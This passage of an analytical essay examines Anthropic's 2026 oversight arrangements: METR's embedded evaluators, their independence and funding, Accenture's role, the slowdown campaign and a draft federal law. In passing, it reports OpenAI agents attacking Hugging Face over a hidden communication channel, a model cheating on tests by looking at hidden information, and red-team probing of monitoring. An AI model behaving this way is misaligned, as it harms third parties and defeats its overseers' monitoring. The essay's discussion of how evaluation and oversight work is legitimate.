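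The quarrel with Nvidia also hurts Anthropic, though nobody has estimated by how much. AI companies need ever more computing power, and Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips. Anthropic can withstand the quarrel better than most because two of its cloud partners make their own chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners, but noted that business customers kept paying premium prices.

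Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt the company. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* analysis of what Anthropic and Amodei had published that year. The analysis found that five in every 1,000 words were about risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics said the warnings helped bring about the June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models. Anthropic evidently didn't expect the order, so the order is weak evidence of why the company gave the warnings.

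The lost sales and unnecessary quarrels make pure self-interest an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out mixed motives. Amodei can believe that Chinese AI is dangerous and also know that restricting it will help his company.

### Writing a rule that treats open and closed models alike

A fair test would measure how much harm a determined person could do with a model as its developer releases it. Testers would try to get past a closed model's filters, and they would train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, since any user could do the same.

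Suppose 6 percent of novices can complete some dangerous task with existing tools, and the law allows a new model to raise that figure to no more than 10 percent. The results below are made up.

| Model | Success without safeguards | Success after testers attack the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong closed model, good filters | 20% | 8% | Pass |
| Strong closed model, weak filters | 20% | 18% | Fail |
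| The same strong model, downloadable | 20% | 20% | Fail |
| Weaker downloadable model | 7% | 7% | Pass |

This rule would still restrict strong open models more, but only because they are more dangerous once released. It would also stop a closed company with poor filters, which a rule based on release method would not. Testers should also check how well a closed company protects its weights, because someone who steals them can publish them.

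It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. Once anyone can download a model with a 20 percent success rate, existing tools already provide that rate, and an equally dangerous new model adds almost nothing. Restricting the new model anyway would burden later developers without making anyone safer. But if a law counted only the added risk, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. Company safety frameworks have the same problem when they depend on rivals' conduct.

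The tester should have no stake in the outcome and should charge small developers little or nothing. A deadline would also help, because an open-weight developer could lose its whole market during a six-month test, even if the model passes. Anthropic's support for these details would be better evidence of its motives than its support for testing in general.

A purely American test would have a larger gap, because it could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a model but not Moonshot in China. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's open model had scored 47.7 on a common index of ability, against 53.9 for one of Moonshot's older models, so the rule might restrain weaker developers and miss stronger ones. Congress could forbid American companies to use foreign models that haven't passed, but criminals would download them anyway, which is Amodei's own objection to a ban. He accepts that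 testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

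## METR as an outside evaluator inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic let six employees of METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI models, run some of its safety tests from inside its offices, with almost the same access as its own risk staff. Dario Amodei had proposed such embedded evaluators a month earlier, as part of a plan to slow AI development. Critics replied within days that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it. In a post that drew nearly five million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

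### What METR does

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems. Its best-known work measures the length of the longest tasks AI agents can complete by themselves. According to METR's *Why donate?*, that length doubled about every seven months over six years. METR also reviews companies' risk reports, looks for weaknesses in their internal monitoring and investigates incidents.

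Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It began as ARC Evals, inside Paul Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation, renamed METR, in December 2023. In its early years METR stressed that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had only run informal pilots without the access a proper evaluation would need.

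### What the six evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reason for the arrangement. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators who can report their conclusions.

The six-person METR team has desks, company laptops and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the designs because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when a question depends on them. Even METR researchers who work with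 Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

These precautions are reasonable, because an organisation that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

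Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, for biological and chemical risks | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | None named yet | More information | Without approval, after redactions |
| Highest | METR | Like an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

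No law requires Anthropic to keep METR on as an evaluator. In September the two had an eight-week agreement, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. If later agreements are as short, Anthropic could drop an unwelcome evaluator just by not renewing.

### Bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. The table adds financial auditors, the other obvious comparison, and uses American rules for both professions.

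| | Bank examiner | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | A committee of the company's board | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks | The company | METR's donors |
| Can the company dismiss them? | No | Yes, but it must hire another | No law prevents it |
| What the public learns | Very little | A short formal opinion | Full reports, minus redactions |
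| Power over the company | Can order changes | Can refuse to approve the accounts | None, except publicity |
| Conflicts of interest | Law restricts owning shares in, or borrowing from, banks they examine | Law bars shares in the client; the lead partner must rotate after five years | METR's own policy and Anthropic's criteria |

METR has an advantage over auditors on payment, because an auditor who upsets a client may lose the fee. It also has an advantage over bank examiners on publication, because their reports on individual banks are mostly secret. But examiners can order a bank to stop reckless lending, while METR can only tell people what it finds.

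Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Global Security Mag, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns a security-testing company, told the same publication that the arrangement was the best news he had seen all week. The two views are compatible, because six people with good access are far better than none but can't check everything. The public won't be able to tell what they didn't check from what they checked and found safe.

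### Friends and former colleagues

SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away at any time. Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to avoid oversight.

Gyges's best evidence on independence came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. By that standard, METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether.

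The history of the two organisations supports this. Christiano and Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky once shared a house, and Ajeya Cotra of METR used to work at Open Philanthropy. METR's staff also helped to invent the kind of safety framework they now help to assess. Financial auditors may not audit their own work, because people are reluctant to report that their own ideas have failed.

The prospect of a job at an AI company may influence METR's evaluators even more than old friendships do. METR recruits from the same small group of researchers as the AI companies, which can pay far more. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if METR's donors have no connection with the company.

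Close ties help an evaluator because people tell more to someone they trust. But trust also makes it harder to write a report that could cost a friend's employer a lot of money. Anthropic's published criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. The criteria would be stronger if they also covered close relationships and job offers.

### Who pays METR

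Bass argued that METR can't afford to criticise Anthropic because it needs the company's shares to rise. In Bass's account, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna put their Anthropic shares into their foundation, Good Ventures, which pays for much of the AI safety field, including METR. Bass added that the same money supports journalism that frightens people about AI, which makes METR's work seem more necessary.

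Protos, which reported the claim without judging whether it was true, collected much of the evidence needed to check it.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | Not in money. METR takes none from AI companies but uses their free model access |
| The foundation's stake is worth over $7 billion | Plausible, but at the top of the range |
| The stake is most of the foundation's wealth | Probably a little under half in May 2026 |
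| METR depends on the foundation | Not shown. METR doesn't list it as a donor, but its list is incomplete |
| METR would fail if Anthropic failed | Unlikely |

The $7 billion comes from *Forbes*, which estimated that the couple had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent is $7.7 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments together without naming Anthropic, so nobody can confirm the stake from the filing. If the filing counted the shares at $500 million or less, the foundation had at least $9.6 billion in other assets, and a $7.7 billion stake would be about 45 percent of the foundation's total assets. A higher share price since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November could have raised that share above half.

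Even if Anthropic's shares became worthless, the foundation's other assets would be more than 100 times what METR raised in its latest round. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced that the round had brought in around $71 million in commitments over six months. The announcement's summary didn't break the sum down by donor. Protos doubled that to get $142 million a year, but donors often spread a commitment over several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

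Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Both statements can be true, but they resolve little, because Coefficient advises the foundation on where to give. A foundation has an interest in the success of a company that has added billions to its assets, even if nobody will get rich from it.

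METR's list of supporters does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that provided METR's first large donation, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and a number of individuals. The list also includes funds that pool money from several donors and ends with "many others", so money from Good Ventures may still reach METR indirectly. In 2022, however, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave a grant to the Alignment Research Center while the evaluation team that became METR was part of it.

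Critics could find a more direct link in that list, which includes Schmidt Sciences and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their main donors, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, were both early investors in Anthropic. But the two funders are very unlikely to account for most of METR's new money, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that they would give only about $50 million combined to the whole field in 2026.

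The financial incentive for METR to flatter Anthropic also looks small. Suppose a kind review raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent, or $9.65 billion. A foundation with 0.8 percent of the shares would gain about $77 million. If 1 percent of that gain eventually reached METR, it would receive about $770,000, roughly 1 percent of what it had just raised. In exchange, METR would be risking its reputation for honesty, the main thing it has to offer donors. METR also needs researchers more than money. Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough of them despite the funds it had raised.

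Bass's claim about journalism has better support. Coefficient's records list two grants totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting. But the movement's donors were already paying for work on AI risk in 2017, four years before Anthropic first raised money, so they can't have adopted the cause to support those Anthropic shares.

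METR may face a larger conflict of interest in the future, because Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth and a lot of it will probably go to AI safety. METR was once open to gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, within limits, but its policy now bars donations made by them or at their direction. As METR states it, the rule would not obviously rule out donations from a founder who had left the company, or from a fund that had mixed the founder's money with other people's.

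METR could answer most of this by publishing how much each large donor gives and which of them hold shares in companies it assesses. It already promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and donors who object to being named could give elsewhere.

### Shared beliefs about risk

Even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic and no donors who own its shares might agree with the company about most things. METR and Anthropic's leaders both think humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. People who share that belief may look hard for signs that a model is scheming and give less attention to other harms. They may also be inclined to trust a company that describes the danger in the same words.

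Bass thought METR would exaggerate the danger from AI, while Gyges thought it would be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Both could be right, but an exaggerated warning would probably not help Anthropic, since the government had switched off its models in June over a security concern.

METR's November work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research offers a rare chance to compare its staff's expectations with their findings. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher now at METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The estimate was nearly double the earlier pace, so the researchers didn't simply confirm their own forecast. Because Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication, outsiders can't tell whether people with other assumptions would have read it differently.

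### METR's record on Anthropic and OpenAI

If METR were protecting Anthropic, its reports should be more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. METR has now published enough on both companies to check for this. In the table, "sabotage" means an AI model secretly undermining the people who use or oversee it.

| Date | Company | What METR did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Reviewed a report on sabotage by its models | Found the redactions justified on balance |
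| March 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Found the evidence generally clear, with some exceptions |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Attacked part of its internal monitoring for three weeks | Found several new weaknesses |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed its case on automated research | Found the evidence inadequate |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Described how the agents had behaved and worked together |
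| October 2026 | OpenAI | Attacked its internal monitoring for three weeks, with Redwood Research | Found a number of new weaknesses |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Measured how much AI speeds up its research | Found progress at about twice the earlier pace |

The May review was METR's sharpest public criticism of Anthropic. The company had argued, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys, because its earlier randomised trial had found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

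METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also criticized Anthropic for ignoring the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself. Six months later, METR was measuring such a speed-up at Anthropic.

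Anthropic prepared changes to its report after seeing the criticism. METR then published a review of the original report and a review of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. An evaluator trying to spare the company embarrassment would have published only the review of the revision.

METR's work on OpenAI looks similar. Its August investigation with Redwood described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days. Business Standard also reported that METR had found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult tests by looking at hidden information. These findings were more embarrassing than a badly designed survey, but OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. METR ran the same kind of three-week test on the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses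 at both.

This record is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it would oppose the company when more was at stake. In May and November, METR found fault with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research but agreed, perhaps correctly, that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR has not yet said publicly that a model Anthropic wants to sell is too dangerous to release, and nobody knows how either organisation would behave if it did.

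### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also showed that an outside evaluator can have access to evidence it cannot publish. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

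Anthropic's reason is believable, because a study of what speeds up AI research is bound to contain useful hints for competitors. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything the company preferred to keep quiet. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. This was probably because the work had begun under older terms. The first report under the October terms will be a better test of how much Anthropic lets METR publish.

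The evidence METR saw often had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a summary is usually enough only when the evidence is clear. Other experts need to see ambiguous evidence themselves to judge whether METR weighed it sensibly.

As evaluators see more confidential information, the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust. In 2025 METR was mostly checking arguments that readers could also examine, but by November it was asking them to accept an estimate whose basis they couldn't see. Its friendships and donors therefore matter more now than when it had less access to confidential information.

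The assessment still carried some risk for Anthropic. It came out just before the company's stock-market listing, and five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR may have helped prompt that admission, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be close to the threshold.

### Accenture and the White House accord

Bass's payroll charge fits the consulting firm Accenture better than it fits METR. In September Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, which for Anthropic averages at least $200 million a year.

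Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. When it announced this, Anthropic said it would prefer the money to come from a common pool or a government, but that neither source of funding exists yet. Stanciuc also noted that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore also a customer of the company it evaluates, and it has a business interest in its own clients' confidence in Claude.

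Accenture has weaker known ties to effective altruism than METR does, so critics who worry mainly about the movement might find it more reassuring. By ordinary auditing standards, however, Accenture has the greater conflict of interest. Auditors also depend on fees from the companies they audit, but the law limits what else they can sell those companies. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

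On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and Anthropic says that signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a consultant who needs permission to publish, but the public would learn far more if the company instead satisfied it by letting a group like METR work inside the company with a right to object.

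The accord at least makes it awkward for a signatory to have no evaluator. It also makes Anthropic's decision to have one weaker evidence of sincerity, because five competitors have now promised something similar. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish without a veto is better evidence, because the accord apparently doesn't require it.

### How to make evaluators more independent

Pooled funding would deal with the problem of payment. Suppose the accord's six signatories each paid $50 million a year into a common fund, for a total of $300 million a year, and a board with no ties to them chose the evaluators and decided where to send them. No company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. METR would have to decide whether accepting this funding broke its rule against taking AI companies' money. Governments could pay instead, and some already support METR on a smaller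 scale. Besides the British institute's contribution, METR has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

Rotating evaluators would help with personal ties, but the field is short of qualified people. Replacing METR every few years would lose most of what its staff had learned about Anthropic's systems. It would be more practical to rotate the individuals, as audit firms do with lead partners, and to make them wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have assessed. METR would probably have to pay its staff more to get them to agree.

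METR and Anthropic share beliefs, so there should be a second evaluator that starts from different ones. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face has its own commercial interest in how people judge closed models, but its staff would probably ask questions that METR's wouldn't. If two evaluators with different sympathies reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have much better reason to believe it.

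Only a law could give evaluators real authority. It could let them demand documents, make it an offence to mislead them and stop a company from removing them over their findings. But the administration that blacklisted Anthropic in February over a contract dispute could have used a right of inspection to harass it, so the evaluators would also need protection from the government.

Redactions are easier to fix. A company could let its evaluator give the full report to a public body that already handles secret information, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. That body could then say whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusion. Anthropic could offer this for METR's November assessment without waiting for a law or its competitors.

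## Calls to slow AI development and Anthropic's draft law

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. By then more than 1,100 AI workers had signed a letter on the subject, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world in a day. Some critics concluded that effective altruists had arranged these events. In October a leaked draft bill showed what Anthropic was asking Congress for, and safety advocates were its angriest critics.

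### The letter, the resignation and the first essay

The campaign's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Anthropic had warned in June that this could happen within two years and urged the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing only days before.

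In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made the danger easier to picture. On 28 July employees of the big AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter left open when to use these measures, though critics often describe it as a demand to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to press coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief.

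Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

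Coxon revealed no secrets. When *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet", according to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to him. He was forecasting where competition would lead. He also left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. If so, making that forecast in public cost him a lot of money.

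Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce that danger. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with China.

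### Did effective altruists coordinate the campaign?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, says it found evidence of "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It cites jobs, grants, forum accounts, friendships and former partners that it says connect the letter's organisers, the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the first people to share Coxon's posts. Many of these links are real, but others are wrong or prove less than the article suggests.

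| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise the letter | Yes, the letter acknowledges both |
| Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, come from the movement | Hedley has clear ties. Both men also used to work at OpenAI, which is a simpler reason for them to organise AI workers |
| Hedley's former employer, Longview, took FTX money | Hedley joined in 2024, after FTX had collapsed |
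| Jason Crawford, who founded an institute where Adler worked, is an effective altruist | Doubtful. He is a leader of a separate movement that promotes technological progress |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | He finances the first and co-founded the second, whose president is Max Tegmark |
| Anthropic is the main funder of Public First | It is the largest known donor, but has probably supplied less than half the money |
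| METR's and Redwood's researchers have long-standing ties to the movement | Broadly yes, though not every detail is confirmed |
| *AI 2040* is a "doomsday" model | It is a proposal for international limits on AI |

The article also places the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, in the aftermath of the attack. But *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as drawn from a larger bill that its sponsors had published on 4 June. The attack can't have inspired the act, though it may have affected the timing.

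The Stanford Review adds that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so such rankings are normally based on gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee. Obernolte's bill was stricter than Anthropic's draft in important ways, which would be surprising if he were doing the company a favour.

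The best evidence of coordination is the timing around Coxon's posts. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before they appeared. Within 15 minutes of the posts, three people from safety groups had shared them, although his account was new and had no followers. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names them as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. A programme officer at Coefficient Giving was the fourteenth person to share the posts. At least some of these people very probably knew what was coming.

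Coxon has partly confirmed this. In *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile carried by the *Hindustan Times*, he said he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Yet when Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he answered "Not at all". That answer was misleading, and it is compatible with his earlier statement only if he didn't count advice as working with someone.

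Townhall also reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. If he did, it suggests he cared about long-term risks before he joined OpenAI, but a scholarship four years earlier gives nobody much control over him. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon was a long-time "doomer" who entered the industry and chose his moment to speak, although he also calls Coxon's fears heartfelt. The *Journal*'s profile doesn't fit Goertzel's account well. A former colleague called Coxon a "normal researcher", and a friend had tried without success to talk him out of pretraining work.

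Advocates for almost any cause give a newspaper an exclusive, alert their allies and choose a good day. OpenAI also briefed journalists in advance about GPT-2. Such planning shows that Coxon had help. A critic alleging a hidden motive would need evidence that the people involved wanted something other than what they said, such as messages about how a slowdown would raise the value of Anthropic's shares. The Stanford Review asks what the network's "ultimate motives" might be, but suggests none and offers no such evidence. amuse on X stresses that Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and also funds groups that shared the posts, but concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

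Anyone who argues that the campaign served Anthropic's investors also has to explain why Coxon called the company reckless weeks before it published its share prospectus, and why Calvin denounced its draft bill a month later.

Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, and David Sacks, who has made a similar argument about Coxon, once edited it. It would be unfair to conclude from these ties that Sacks planned the article, and the same caution applies to the ties between safety researchers.

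### What Anthropic's draft would have required

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act. The draft put proposals the company had published in June into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), those proposals covered only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover rich laboratories with no product, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out.

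These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would assess them regularly. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* says companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the pay didn't depend on the results.

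The government could have stopped a model only in this way:

1. The Commerce Department finds a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency may suspend it.
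4. The judge weighs the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, among other things.

The figures in Anthropic's draft come from a California law, SB 53, and Obernolte and his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, had already used them in their June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53 uses them to define the dangers a company has to plan for, and gives the state no power to stop a release. Anthropic's draft, however, would also have used them to decide when the government may act. A threshold that is sensible for planning may be too high for an emergency, because officials would have to wait until a very large disaster was close. The damage figure was also twice the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

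### The FRONTIER Act

Safety advocates judged the draft mainly against the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. The act's requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table uses a summary in amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* and comments, reprinted by Mowshowitz, from Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy.

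| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Must register with the Commerce Department | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
| Who needs continuing assessment | All covered developers | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Power to write new rules | Almost none | Strong |
| Emergency halt | The department must first persuade a judge | The government can impose a provisional order, with limited court review |
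| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Narrower override, with exceptions |

The two bills may use the same standard for an emergency, because FRONTIER also requires an imminent catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in who has to go to court. FRONTIER would let the government restrict a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until officials had convinced a judge, and even a few days' delay might matter if the model had escaped.

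Anthropic's draft was stronger in places. Bullock thought it gave auditors better access to information and more continuous work. Some people also consider FRONTIER too weak. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed it but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Why safety advocates attacked the draft

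Bullock was the mildest critic. He called the draft "pretty reasonable", but thought any new bill should go further than FRONTIER after the summer's incidents. He was surprised that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. If companies can choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have an incentive to offer the cheapest and least bothersome inspection.

Calvin wrote that he was "viscerally angry" and that existing law protected people better than the draft did. The draft appeared to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and it made federal suspension very difficult. States have already tried to use the kind of power Calvin wanted to protect. Mowshowitz noted that eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place.

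Anthropic said in its June proposals that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures the company was proposing. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, said that the draft was weaker than those proposals, and in places weaker than the state laws it would replace. This is the most damaging criticism because it rests on Anthropic's own standard, so people can accept it without agreeing with Bores about the risks.

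Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared what the government might do to it more than it feared a government too weak to control AI companies. Anthropic had reason to be afraid, because the administration had blacklisted it in February and ordered it to take its newest models offline for foreigners in June. Even Bullock accepted that it might make sense to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft would leave in place export controls, which the government had used in June. The draft would therefore have offered limited protection against another order like June's, while still restricting the government's new safety powers.

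Cimino answered the critics two days after the Politico story, in a statement that Mowshowitz also reprinted. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He said courts deciding on suspensions should act quickly in an emergency but apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He defended the thresholds as California's but agreed it was probably time to revisit them. He also pointed out that the draft took account of the summer's events by letting a court halt a model inside a company and requiring reports of models that break out of containment.

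Amodei's reply made some concessions on state law and far fewer on suspensions. By 30 November he had gone further, writing in an essay that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas. He may have changed his mind under criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* offers a less charitable explanation, that Anthropic wrote the essay for the public and the draft for congressional staff. A revised draft that matched the essay would settle which explanation is right, but the essay named no bill text or sponsor for its main new proposal.

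### The opposite complaint

Sacks called federal testing a "DMV for AI" in August, two months before the draft leaked. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Sacks expected long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. According to press reports, Anthropic's draft would not create such a queue, because a company could release a model after its own tests unless a judge stopped it.

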